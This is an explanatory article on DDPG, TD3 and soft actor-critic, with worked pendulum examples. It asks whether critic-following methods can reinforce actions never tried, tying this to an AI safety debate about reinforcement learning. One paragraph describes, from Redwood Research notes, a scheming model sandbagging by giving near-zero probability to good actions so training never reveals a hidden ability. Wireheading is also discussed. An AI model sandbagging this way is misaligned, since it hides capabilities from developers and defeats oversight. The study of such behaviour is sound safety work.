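# How DDPG, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic Follow a Learned Critic Toward Actions Never Tried

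## Reinforcement learning and the claim that only tried actions are reinforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward. After the system acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to collect more reward over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and, more recently, train language models.

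In many reinforcement learning algorithms, the system tries something, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic, which date from 2015 to 2018, instead train a network to predict how good any action would be, then shift the system's behaviour in the direction that raises the prediction. They suit problems where an action is a continuous quantity such as a force. The network also makes predictions for actions the system has never tried, which matters for the argument in AI safety that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred.

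### States, actions and values

A single motorised joint is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a simulated task from a standard software library, consists of a rod fixed at one end, which a controller must swing upright by applying torque. At each time step the controller receives the state s, three numbers that give the cosine and sine of the rod's angle and its angular velocity. It responds with an action a, a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. The environment, meaning the simulated physics, then moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r. With φ for the angle from upright and ω for the angular velocity, the reward is

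r = −(φ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 a²)

The best possible reward is zero, when the rod stands upright and still with no torque on it, and the worst is about −16.3. An episode starts from a random angle and lasts 200 steps.

The torque enters this formula only through the last term, which never exceeds 0.004. Nearly everything a torque does, for good or ill, therefore shows up in later rewards, as the rod climbs or falls back. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each further step into the future counting slightly less:

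G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99.

The policy, or actor, is the network that maps a state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s). Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that policies for continuous actions typically have a Gaussian output. For the joint, the network computes a mean torque μ and a spread σ, and the controller draws its torque from that Gaussian.

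Q(s,a) is the return to expect after applying torque a in state s and following the policy from then on. Nobody gives the controller this function. In DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate it. One way to train a critic would be to wait for the end of each episode and fit the returns that followed each action, but those are noisy. The usual method is bootstrapping, in which the critic's target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state:

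target = r + γQ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the torque the policy would choose in s′. Suppose a torque of 1.2 brings a reward of −4 and the critic values the next state and torque at −150. With γ at 0.99 the target is −4 − 148.5, or −152.5. If the critic's present value for the torque of 1.2 is −160, training moves it up towards −152.5. Only the −4 in that target is an observation.

Reinforcement learning algorithms train on transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Some algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Whether an algorithm can do this depends on a distinction Murphy draws between on-policy methods, where the current policy must have selected the actions, and off-policy methods, where the actions can come from any source, including human demonstrations. Murphy's table lists REINFORCE and PPO as on-policy, and DDPG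 and soft actor-critic as off-policy. An off-policy method's buffer may well contain torques that the current policy would rarely choose.

### The score-function gradient

Let θ be the weights of the policy network and J(θ) the expected return. Improving the policy by gradient ascent requires ∇J, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest. But the return depends on the weights through the physics of the rod, and the algorithm has no model of that physics.

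There is a standard way round this, which Murphy sets out. The probability of a whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's:

p(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

For any positive probability, ∇p = p ∇log p. Applying this inside the average turns the gradient of the expected return into the expectation of the return times ∇log p(trajectory). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates. What is left involves the policy alone:

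∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × scoreₜ ]

The score can be the return of the whole episode. It can also be Gₜ, the return from step t onwards, because the torque at step t cannot affect earlier rewards. (Strictly, Gₜ needs a further factor γᵗ, which can be included in the score.) Subtracting a baseline b(sₜ), roughly the return expected from that state, reduces the noise without changing the expectation. The term "score" is a little confusing here because in statistics "score function" means ∇log π itself, and the estimator is named after that factor.

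The expectation runs over every trajectory the policy could produce. No computer can average over all of them, so REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs the policy and uses what happened. After an episode it changes the weights by

Δθ = η Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (Gₜ − b(sₜ))

with η a small step size. Every aₜ in this sum is an executed action, a torque that the controller applied to the rod. It has to be, because Gₜ is the return that followed it. A torque that the controller never applied has no Gₜ and contributes no term.

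For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/σ². Suppose the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation σ is 0.4, and the controller draws a torque of 0.9 and gets a better return than the baseline. The derivative is 0.4/0.16 = 2.5, so the update pushes the mean up, towards 0.9. If the return were worse than the baseline, the update would push the mean down.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a later method that limits how far a single update can change the policy's probabilities, keeps this structure. It replaces Gₜ − b(sₜ) with an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average action in that state. The usual estimate adds up terms of the form rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is a learned network's estimate of the value of a state as a whole. The score therefore depends partly on a learned network, but each term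 also includes an observed reward and next state.

An action no longer has to be tried once the whole score comes from a critic. Murphy lists Q(s,a) among the permissible scores, and a network can compute Q(s, 1.8) even if a torque of 1.8 was never applied. It is then possible to drop the log-probability and differentiate the score with respect to the action. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) classifies such methods as pathwise gradient estimators. They are less general than score-function estimators because they require knowing how the outcome depends on the sampled quantity, but they have lower variance. DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic all use this method. They can't differentiate the physics of the rod, which is unknown, so they differentiate the critic.

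### The claim, its exception and its scope

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, against the assumption that a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner held that reward changes the network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that nothing in this process guarantees the network will care about reward. One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proved to converge to the best possible policy, and the best policy for collecting reward might well be wireheading, which means seizing control of one's own reward signal. Turner replied that the conditions of those proofs fail in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so real agents will not explore that exhaustively, and they will not reach wireheading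 through exploration.

Wei Dai responded in the comments with a story about how it might happen anyway. An agent receives its reward as an input, notices that the number tracks its behaviour, and concludes that raising the number on purpose would be bad. Dai suggested that the training algorithm might then in effect detect that a slight modification changing this conclusion to "good" would increase expected reward, and make that modification.

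Quintin Pope rejected the last step because policy gradient does not look ahead in the way Dai described, though one could imagine training algorithms that do. If the agent does not explore in the direction of answering "good", Pope wrote, "then there's no gradient in that direction".

Matthew "Vaniver" Gray was unconvinced, at least in part. If some parameter of the network already governs how hard the policy tries for reward, then in Gray's view the gradient will obviously push that parameter up. Yet Gray accepted that the algorithm cannot reinforce actions in the environment that the agent has never tried. Oliver Sourbut, guessing at what Pope had in mind, then gave the most careful version. With unlimited exploration the gradient would indeed push the way Dai said. Exploration is never unlimited, though, and in policy-gradient estimation that relies on samples and does no lookahead, "an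 action which has never been tried can not be reinforced". Sourbut attached an exception in brackets: it can happen as a side effect of generalisation by function approximation. (Sourbut also remarked that half the point of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough, and doubted that such simple ones would be the first to scale to general intelligence.)

With function approximation, one network with one set of weights computes the policy for all states and actions, so an update based on one action also changes the probabilities of others. The Gaussian joint already behaves this way. If the good result at 0.9 moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.6, the whole bell curve shifts. The probability density rises by about 24 percent at 0.9 and more than doubles at 1.8, which nobody has tried, though from a very low level. This is a substantial exception to the claim that only tried actions are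 reinforced. But the update used no information about 1.8, and it would have been exactly the same if a torque of 1.8 sent the rod spinning past the top every time. A critic, by contrast, assigns a value to 1.8 itself, which may be right or wrong, and the policy can move in response to that value.

In the original essay, Turner allowed that the choice of algorithm might matter but said the key lessons probably hold in general. On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note at the top limiting the argument to "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Both use the score-function gradient. But DDPG is also model-free, meaning that it learns no simulator of its environment, and the "PG" in its name stands for "policy gradient". The note's wording therefore doesn't settle whether the argument covers methods that follow a critic.

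The limits of the claim matter because people have built on it. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post about training objectives, begins with an old thought experiment in which someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing the building up. The post then surveys the objectives of policy-training methods from REINFORCE to PPO and the ones common for language models, but does not cover DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic. The author finds a trend towards moving probability from worse actions to better ones while changing the policy as little as possible at each update. From this the author infers that a trained model will generally not blow up the building, even if it predicts a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The author calls these takeaways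 uninformed, notes that a lower propensity is not zero, and would prefer to limit changes in outcomes rather than changes in actions.

The same premise can also be a reason for worry. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* considers a model that schemes against its developers and wants to hide some ability from them. The model could put very low probability on the actions that would perform well, so that training never samples or reinforces them. An algorithm that could raise an action's probability based only on a prediction might prevent this. It would also weaken the reassurance about the burning building.

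### What counts as an untried action

Sourbut's "never been tried" can mean several things, and in practice an action can fit one meaning but not another. An example is a torque of 1.8 while the rod hangs straight down.

The current policy may not draw an action that an earlier version tried often. Its mean torque in a given position might now be 0.2, with little spread, although an earlier and noisier version applied 1.8 there many times. Plain REINFORCE learns only from fresh episodes, so it doesn't use those old trials. An off-policy method still has them in its replay buffer and trains its critic on them. If its policy then moves towards 1.8, it is returning to an action whose result is already known.

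Or the data may contain no such torque near this state. For example, the buffer might hold thousands of torques around 1.8, all from moments when the rod was close to upright. The critic will still output a value for 1.8 at the bottom of the swing, but that value depends on how the network generalizes from what it learned near the top. The data support for a state is the set of actions close to those executed near that state, and here 1.8 lies outside it.

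Finally, a controller may never have applied such a torque in any state. If the recorded torques stop at 1.5, for example, the critic's estimates for larger torques are extrapolations. This is the most literal reading of "never tried", but probably not the most important one for safety, since an extreme strategy can consist of ordinary movements in a situation where nobody has made them before. Because torque is continuous, a controller almost never applies exactly the same torque twice, so "tried" has to mean that it tried something close enough. How close is enough depends on the physics and on the network.

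The torque need not have zero probability in any of these cases. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so the policy could draw any torque in the motor's range at any step, and the exact gradient, which is an expectation, includes a contribution from all of them. Pope's "no gradient" is true of the sampled estimate, which includes only the torques that were drawn. If the mean is 0 and the spread is 0.3, a torque above 1.8 is six standard deviations out and has a probability of about one in a billion per step. A million steps, or 5,000 episodes of the pendulum, would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one such torque. With a spread of 0.6, the same number of steps would include about 1,350. The range of possible torques is the same in both runs, but REINFORCE is likely to have samples above 1.8 to reinforce only in the run with the larger spread.

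Language models show the same gap between what is possible and what sampling produces. They choose each token with a softmax, which gives every option a positive probability, so any finite text is possible in principle. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct answers are still so improbable that finite sampling will not reveal them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is close to zero when s is far below 1/n. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 at the 95 percent confidence level.

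Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on questions with automatically checkable answers, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in every overall comparison. The number of apparent discoveries also depends on how many attempts are allowed. On a set of dice problems, the original model solved nothing in four attempts per question, 54 percent in 2,048 attempts, and everything in 8,192. The trained model solved 18 percent on the first attempt. A comparison limited to four attempts would therefore have wrongly suggested that training had found solutions the original model could not produce.

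The training methods in these comparisons belong to the score-function family and learn from the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues also compared one such method, DAPO, with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates solutions supplied to it, using the same starting model and mathematics dataset for both. With 256 attempts per question, the model trained with DAPO solved fewer questions than the starting model on four of six benchmarks, while the model trained with supervised fine-tuning did not solve fewer on any. Supplied solutions can include steps that the model would rarely or never have generated itself.

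## The deterministic policy gradient and DDPG

When only a few actions are possible, a controller can compute Q(s,a) for each one and choose the best. But a torque can have any value within a range, so the controller would have to solve an optimisation problem at every time step, and for an arm with several joints it would have to optimise all the torques together. Silver, Lever and colleagues avoided this search in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). Their method computes how the critic's value would change if the torque were slightly larger, then adjusts the policy's weights to move its output in the direction that raises that value. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) applied the method to deep networks a year later.

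### The update

The policy in this method is deterministic: for each state, the network outputs a single torque μ(s), with no spread around it. For one state, the change in the weights is

Δθ = η ∇θ μ(s) × ∇ₐQ(s,a), with the slope taken at a = μ(s)

The first factor, the Jacobian of the actor, gives the change in the torque for a small change in each weight. The second is the slope of Q with respect to the action. Their product, the critic gradient, follows from the chain rule, because the weights change the torque and the torque changes the predicted return.

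Suppose the policy outputs a torque of 0.5 newton metres, where the critic predicts a return of −150 and its slope is 3 per newton metre. Suppose also that the torque rises by 0.2 newton metres per unit increase in one of the policy's weights. The gradient for that weight is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.03, the torque by 0.006 and the predicted return by 0.018. The update changes all the network's weights at once, and if there are several joints, each weight's gradient sums their contributions. The formula contains no probability, observed return or executed action, but executed actions still affect the update through the critic, which learned its slope from them.

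Each state suggests its own change to the shared weights, so the method averages over states:

∇J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) × ∇ₐQ(s,a) at a = μ(s) ]

The average is over the states that the policy visits, with later states discounted. It is the exact gradient of the expected return, by the deterministic policy gradient theorem, provided that Q is the policy's true value function. Researchers had previously believed that no such gradient existed, or that computing it required a model of the environment. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Hafner and Riedmiller's NFQCA algorithm, published in 2011, already moved a neural network policy along the slope of a neural network critic, though without the theorem.

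### Why the visited states add no further term

The theorem is a little surprising because its formula for the derivative of an average over visited states has no term for how a change in the policy changes which states the rod visits. The proof, in the supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, accounts for this effect as follows.

The value of a state under the policy is V(s) = Q(s,μ(s)), and Q itself is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

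Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

A small change in the weights affects V(s) in three ways. The new torque earns a different immediate reward. It also changes the probabilities of the next states. And the next states themselves have new values, because the policy will act differently once it gets there. The first two effects depend on the weights only through the torque in s, and together they are exactly what the slope of Q measures. So

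∇V(s) = ∇θ μ(s) × ∇ₐQ(s,a) + γ E[ ∇V(s′) ]

The same equation holds for s′ and every state after it. Substituting it repeatedly leaves a sum of slope terms over all the states the policy goes on to visit, which is the average in the theorem. The slope of Q already accounts for the shift in visited states.

This is easy to check with a small example. A cart starts at position 0 and moves a distance a on each of two steps. The only reward comes at the end and equals minus the squared distance from a mark at 3. The policy has one weight, θ, and always moves the cart by θ. Without discounting, the return is −(2θ − 3)², whose derivative at θ = 1 is 4. The theorem gives the same number by adding the slopes of Q on the two steps. On the first step, Q(0,a) is −(a + 1 − 3)², because the policy will add a move of 1 afterwards, and the slope of Q at a = 1 is 2. On the second step, the cart is at 1,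 Q(1,a) is −(1 + a − 3)², and the slope at a = 1 is again 2. The slope on the first step already includes the effect of a larger first move on where the second move begins.

The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action. A reward that a robot earns only for actions inside a narrow interval breaks this assumption, because Q then jumps at the interval's edges and has no gradient there.

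### The term that the off-policy version drops

A deterministic policy explores badly because it always takes the same action in a given state. Silver and colleagues therefore also let a different, noisier policy collect the data. The objective becomes the learned policy's value averaged over the states this behaviour policy visits, and the exact gradient is the average of ∇V(s) over those states. Their off-policy algorithm keeps the first part of ∇V(s), the slope term, and drops the second, γE[∇V(s′)], which measures how changing the weights affects value after the policy leaves s. Dropping it loses nothing when the policy collects its own data, because the average then includes those later states at the right frequency, but data from another policy includes them at the wrong frequency.

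Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, had omitted the same term for stochastic policies because it is hard to estimate from off-policy data, and had given two theorems to justify the omission. They later published an erratum. According to *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018), the result holds only for tabular policies, which, unlike neural networks, have separate weights for every state.

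Imani and colleagues derived the exact gradient and found that it differs from the approximate one only in how much weight it gives each state. The exact gradient accounts for both a state's share of the data and how often the current policy would reach it from the other states in the data. They built a three-state task in which this difference in weighting matters. From the start, an action a leads to state 1 with probability 1 − L(a) and to state 2 with probability L(a), where L is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A second action a then earns a final reward of 2L(−a) in state 1 or L(a) in state 2, but the actor cannot tell the two states apart. Strongly negative actions throughout would earn nearly 2, and strongly positive ones nearly 1.

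The behaviour policy's actions average 1, which leads to state 2 about 70 percent of the time and state 1 about 30 percent. As the action a increases, the reward in state 1 falls twice as fast as the reward in state 2 rises. Weighted by how often each state appears in the data, the fall is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the rise is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the update increases the action. The policy trained with the deterministic policy gradient did learn positive actions in every state. With the exact state weights, it moved to negative actions and performed better.

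There is some disagreement about how general the problem is. *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Feinberg, Wan and colleagues, 2018) states a theorem that, for continuous states, the approximate update raises the off-policy objective as long as Q and the policy are differentiable and the update is not zero. That is hard to reconcile with another result from Imani and colleagues. In a version of their task with two discrete actions, they gave a stochastic actor the exact values and started it close to the best policy, and the approximate update still made it worse. So even a perfect critic doesn't guarantee that an update from stored data improves the policy.

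### The limit theorem

Silver and colleagues also proved that the deterministic policy gradient is a limiting case of the score-function gradient. If a stochastic policy is centred on μ(s) with spread σ, the gradient of its expected return converges to the deterministic policy gradient as σ goes to zero.

Their proof covers distributions with a bounded range, which excludes the Gaussian, but Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, give a short derivation for that case. Write the action as μ + σw, where w is standard Gaussian noise. In a single state, the score-function gradient with respect to μ is

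E[ Q(s, μ + σw) × w/σ ]

Integration by parts turns this into

E[ ∇ₐQ(s, μ + σw) ]

which is the slope of Q averaged over the bell curve. As the curve narrows, the average approaches the slope at μ itself.

In effect, the score-function method measures the slope of Q by trying actions on both sides of the mean μ. Suppose μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, and the policy draws 0.4 and 0.6, where the true values of Q are −150.3 and −149.7. The log-probability derivatives with respect to μ are −10 and 10. With a baseline of −150, the first sample contributes −10 × −0.3 and the second 10 × 0.3, so both give the slope, 3.

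Real returns are noisy, however. If a return differs from Q by 5, the factor of 10 turns that into an error of 50 when estimating a gradient of 3. With σ at 0.01, a typical factor is 100 and the error is 500. For a Gaussian policy, the variance of the estimate grows as 1/σ², as Silver and colleagues note. The sampled score-function gradient therefore becomes useless as σ approaches zero, the same limit in which its expectation equals the deterministic gradient.

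With the true Q, then, the deterministic method's update points in the same direction as the average update of a very narrow stochastic policy, so it has no special access to distant actions. The methods differ in how they obtain the slope. REINFORCE has to execute torques on either side of 0.5 and compare the results. The deterministic method differentiates a learned network, which gives some slope at 0.5 even if no one has applied a torque near 0.5 in that state.

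Each update also depends only on the critic's slope at the policy's current output. If the critic slopes downwards at 0.5, a high predicted value at 1.8 has no influence on a policy that outputs 0.5. But if the critic's values rise all the way from 0.5 to 1.8, repeated updates will move the policy's output to 1.8, and the formula doesn't require the controller to execute any of the torques along the way.

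### Compatible critics

The actor update uses the critic's slope at μ(s) and ignores its values everywhere else. Silver and colleagues used this to describe a class of learned critics that leave the gradient exactly right. They call a critic with weights w compatible with a policy if it meets two conditions:

1. Its slope at μ(s) is ∇θ μ(s)ᵀw, a linear function of w built from the actor's own Jacobian.
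2. The weights w minimise the average squared difference between this slope and the true slope of Q.

Under these conditions, the slope can still be wrong in individual states, but the errors cancel out of the actor update. The update is an average of the Jacobian times the slope, so the errors contribute the average of the Jacobian times the slope error. That average is proportional to the derivative of the squared error, which is zero at the minimum.

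A critic that satisfies the first condition always exists, and has the form

Q(s,a) = V(s) + (a − μ(s))ᵀ ∇θ μ(s)ᵀ w

where V(s) can be any estimate of the state's value. In a given state this is a straight line through the policy's present action. As a prediction of returns, a straight line is absurd. With a value of −150 at 0.5 and a slope of 3, it gives a torque of 100 a return of about +148, in a task where no return can exceed zero. Yet the actor only needs to know whether to increase or decrease a torque of 0.5, and for that the line is sufficient. Silver and colleagues accordingly describe it as a local critic.

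The second condition is harder to meet, because fitting the slope directly would require samples of the true slope, which are difficult to get. In practice Silver and colleagues fit w to values by Q-learning, and expect a smooth critic with nearly correct values to have nearly correct slopes too. They offer no such assurance for learned critics in general, and warn that an update based on such a critic will not necessarily follow the true gradient, "nor indeed will it necessarily be an ...".

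A small error in the critic's values is enough to cause this. Suppose the true Q rises by 3 per newton metre, and the critic's estimate equals the true Q plus a ripple of 0.1 × sin(50a), where a is the torque. The estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1, but its slope swings between −2 and 8, so at some torques the actor would move the wrong way. Training a critic on values does nothing specific to prevent this, and Na and Lee and several others have since returned to this point.

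### The bandit and the octopus arm

Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of gradient most directly on a continuous bandit, a problem with a single state, where each action produces an immediate reward and has no later consequences. Each action was a list of 10, 25 or 50 numbers. The reward was quadratic, with its maximum where every number equals 4, and some directions were ten times as steep as others. The stochastic method used a Gaussian policy and learned its mean and variance. The deterministic method learned a single point and sampled its actions from a Gaussian of fixed width around that point.

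Both methods fitted a compatible critic afresh to each batch of 2m actions by linear regression, then updated the actor once. In 50 dimensions, the critic for the deterministic method had 50 slopes and a constant to fit from 100 executed actions. Silver and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and averaged five runs with the best ones. The deterministic method reached much lower costs, by several orders of magnitude in 50 dimensions, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Fixing the stochastic policy's variance to match the noise in the deterministic method's actions did not remove this advantage.

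"Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms" attributes the deterministic method's advantage on the bandit task to sampling. The stochastic method estimates an average over a 50-dimensional space from sampled actions, whereas the deterministic method computes the slope from the critic in closed form. On three standard tasks with few action dimensions (mountain car, pendulum and a two-dimensional puddle world), the deterministic method was only slightly better. The bandit results are good evidence that following a critic's slope uses executed actions efficiently. They provide little evidence about moving into regions without data, because every update relied on a fresh batch of actions executed around the current policy.

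The octopus arm is a simulated limb of six segments on a rotating base. The state consists of 50 numbers, mostly the positions and velocities of points along the arm. The action consists of 20 numbers, which control three muscles in each segment and the rotation of the base in either direction. The task was to hit a target with any part of the arm. The reward was proportional to how much closer the arm came to the target, with a bonus of 50 for a hit. An episode ended after a hit or 300 steps. Earlier researchers had simplified the problem, either by giving the controller six ready-made patterns of muscle activation or by shortening the arm to four segments.

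Silver and colleagues used all 20 action dimensions and a small neural network as the policy, and all ten training runs reached a good solution. They didn't compare it with another method in this experiment, so the result shows only that the approach works at that size. Even three settings for each action variable would give about 3.5 billion combinations, and the runs lasted around 300,000 steps, so nearly every possible action was literally untried, though a Gaussian policy trained with REINFORCE would also have to generalise from a tiny sample.

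### DDPG, line by line

Most of these critics were linear in their weights. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) wanted to use deep networks for both the actor and the critic. A deep critic does not generally satisfy the compatibility conditions, and they found that simply using deep networks for both was unstable on difficult problems. They borrowed two fixes, a replay buffer and target networks, from DQN, which had learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Their algorithm, DDPG, starts with randomly initialised actor and critic networks, copies each, and then repeats the following steps.

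**Act.** The controller executes a = μ(s) + noise. The noise comes from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which correlates each value with the one before, so the controller pushes in one direction for a while instead of jittering. With the published settings, the noise has a standard deviation slightly under 0.4 and the actor's output ranges from −1 to 1, so the executed actions cover a fairly wide band around the policy's choice.

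DDPG stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer that holds the latest million transitions, then draws a random minibatch of 64 from it. Consecutive steps of an episode resemble one another, so random sampling makes the transitions in a minibatch less correlated.

**Compute the targets.** For each transition in the minibatch, the target is

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

where Q′ and μ′ are the copies, called the target critic and target actor. The reward and next state come from experience. The action μ′(s′) does not. It is what the target actor outputs for s′ now, and the controller may have done something quite different when it was actually in s′.

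DDPG updates the critic's weights to reduce (Q(s,a) − y)², where a is the stored action that the controller executed in s.

**Update the actor.** The algorithm feeds the stored state s to the current actor, obtains μ(s), and computes the critic's slope at that action. It then updates the actor's weights using the formula above, averaged over the minibatch. This step uses neither the stored action nor the stored reward.

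DDPG's target networks are slowly updated copies of the trained networks. At each update, every target weight becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the corresponding trained weight. Without these copies, every update to the critic would also change the target it is trained to match. A change in the trained networks takes about 700 updates to be halfway reflected in the target networks.

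It helps to have a name for an action that the policy produces inside a training computation, where only the critic scores it. Such an action is a drawn action, in contrast to an executed one. The steps divide as follows:

| Step | State | Action | Executed in that state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | current s | μ(s) + noise | Yes |
| Critic regression | stored s | stored a | Yes, at some earlier time |
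| Bootstrap target | stored s′ | μ′(s′) | Not necessarily |
| Actor update | stored s | μ(s) | Not necessarily |

If the earlier transition, in which a torque of 1.2 had a bootstrap target of −152.5, is an old one, the actor may now output −0.3 in the same state. The critic update moves Q(s,1.2) towards the target, which depends on the value of a torque drawn in the next state, say 0.7. The actor update uses the critic's slope at −0.3. If that slope is −2, the update lowers the policy's torque, moving it away from 1.2 regardless of how well 1.2 turned out.

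REINFORCE would have directly made a successful torque of 1.2 more likely. In DDPG, the success can affect the actor only through the critic. Raising the critic's value at 1.2 changes weights that also determine its values elsewhere, and this may or may not increase the slope at the actor's current torque of −0.3. The actor can also move from −0.3 to −0.5 or −1 because the critic's values rise in that direction, even if the buffer contains no such torque near that state.

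The actions the actor chooses also influence the critic. When the actor moves to a torque with a high predicted value, the target actor slowly follows, and that prediction becomes part of the critic's training targets for earlier states. An error in the prediction can therefore spread from state to state before the controller has tried the torque. One result is the overestimation that TD3 tries to correct.

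Exploration noise normally provides the data the critic needs to estimate the slope. If the controller always executed exactly μ(s), all the data for a state would lie at a single torque, and a curve can pass through a single point at any slope. Noise adds data at torques on both sides. The survey in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exploration and critic quality as the weak points of deterministic policy gradients. The two are connected because the critic's slope depends on which torques exploration has tried.

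Lillicrap and colleagues write that Silver and colleagues proved that DDPG's actor update is the policy gradient. But the theorem covers an average over the states that the current policy visits, while DDPG averages over states in the replay buffer. DDPG is therefore an off-policy method that drops a term from the gradient, and it also ignores the discounting of later states. The main justification for the update is that it works in practice.

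Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG with the same settings on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, for at most 2.5 million steps each. They scaled the scores so that random actions scored 0 and a planning algorithm with full access to the simulated physics scored 1. Averaged over five runs, DDPG scored 0.95 on a pendulum task and 0.90 on a running task called cheetah. The original deterministic policy gradient algorithm, with a replay buffer but no target networks, averaged 0.10 and −0.01 on the same tasks. It did just as well as DDPG on one simple reaching task. In a car-racing game, some DDPG runs completed a circuit, while others failed to learn a sensible policy.

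Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the trained critic's estimates with the policy's actual returns. On simple tasks such as the pendulum, the estimates were accurate, with no systematic bias. On harder tasks they were worse, but the policies were often still good. This fits the analysis of the local critic, since an actor can improve as long as the critic's slopes at the actor's own actions point the right way, even if the values are inaccurate. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) observes that the critic's slope with respect to the action still drives the actor in both TD3 and soft actor-critic.

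## Soft actor-critic and gradients through randomly drawn actions

In DDPG, the policy outputs a single torque and a separate process adds exploration noise, whose size an engineer fixes in advance. Soft actor-critic makes the randomness part of the policy. Its network outputs a mean and a spread, like the Gaussian policies that REINFORCE trains, but training uses the critic's slope to adjust both.

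### Differentiating through a random draw

To follow the critic's slope, an algorithm needs to know how the action would change if the policy's weights changed. For a random draw that question has no obvious answer. Reparameterization answers it by separating the randomness from the weights. It writes the action as

a = μ(s) + σ(s) × ξ

where ξ is a random number from a standard Gaussian, which does not depend on the weights. Once ξ is fixed, the action is an ordinary function of the mean and the spread. Raising μ by a small amount raises the action by the same amount, and raising σ changes it by ξ times that amount. The chain rule then gives

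∂Q/∂μ = ∇ₐQ(s,a)

∂Q/∂σ = ξ × ∇ₐQ(s,a)

Suppose the mean is 0.5, the spread is 0.4, and the algorithm draws ξ = 1, so the action is a torque of 0.9. If the critic's slope there is 3, both derivatives are 3, and a step size of 0.01 moves the mean to 0.53 and the spread to 0.43. The same noise would now produce a torque of 0.96. Unlike the REINFORCE update with the same mean, spread and torque, this one needs no observed return.

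One draw is a poor guide to how the spread should change. With ξ = −1 the torque is 0.1, and if the slope is 3 there too, the derivative for the spread is −3, which cancels the derivative from the first draw. On average the spread changes only if the slope varies across the bell curve. If the slope is 5 at 0.1 and 1 at 0.9, as on a hill that flattens towards its top, the two draws still average 3 for the mean, but they average (1 − 5)/2 = −2 for the spread, so the policy narrows. If the slopes were swapped, it would widen. A policy that follows only the critic therefore narrows around the critic's peaks.

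In their tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning through Policy Optimization*, Abbeel and Schulman contrast the two gradients by their effect on trajectories. The score-function gradient changes only the probabilities of trajectories the system has experienced, while the pathwise gradient changes the trajectories themselves. They consider pathwise methods perhaps more sample-efficient when they work, but less generally applicable because the learned critic introduces high bias.

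### Stochastic value gradients

In *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) brought reparameterization to this family of methods, which until then could train only deterministic policies. They treated the randomness of both the policy and the environment as external noise. Their algorithms differ in how far they differentiate through a learned model of the physics. SVG(∞) does so along a whole trajectory, while SVG(1) does so for one step and then uses a learned value function. SVG(0) uses only the slope of Q, without a model. Heess and colleagues call it the stochastic analogue of the deterministic policy gradient, though it can also learn how much noise the policy should have.

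With a replay buffer, SVG(0) takes the critic's slope at the stored action. It computes the noise that would have made the current policy produce that action, then differentiates with that noise held fixed. For example, if the stored torque is 1.2 and the policy's mean in that state is now −0.3 with a spread of 0.4, the noise is (1.2 + 0.3)/0.4 = 3.75. The actor update uses the critic's slope at 1.2, a torque the controller applied and whose immediate reward the critic has trained on.

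The quality of the critic matters more when the critic is the only source of the gradient. On a cart-pole balancing task, Heess and colleagues shrank the first layer of the value network from 200 units to 100 and then 50. The deterministic policy gradient, which relies on Q alone, lost more performance than SVG(1), presumably because SVG(1) also used its model of the physics.

### The soft actor-critic algorithm

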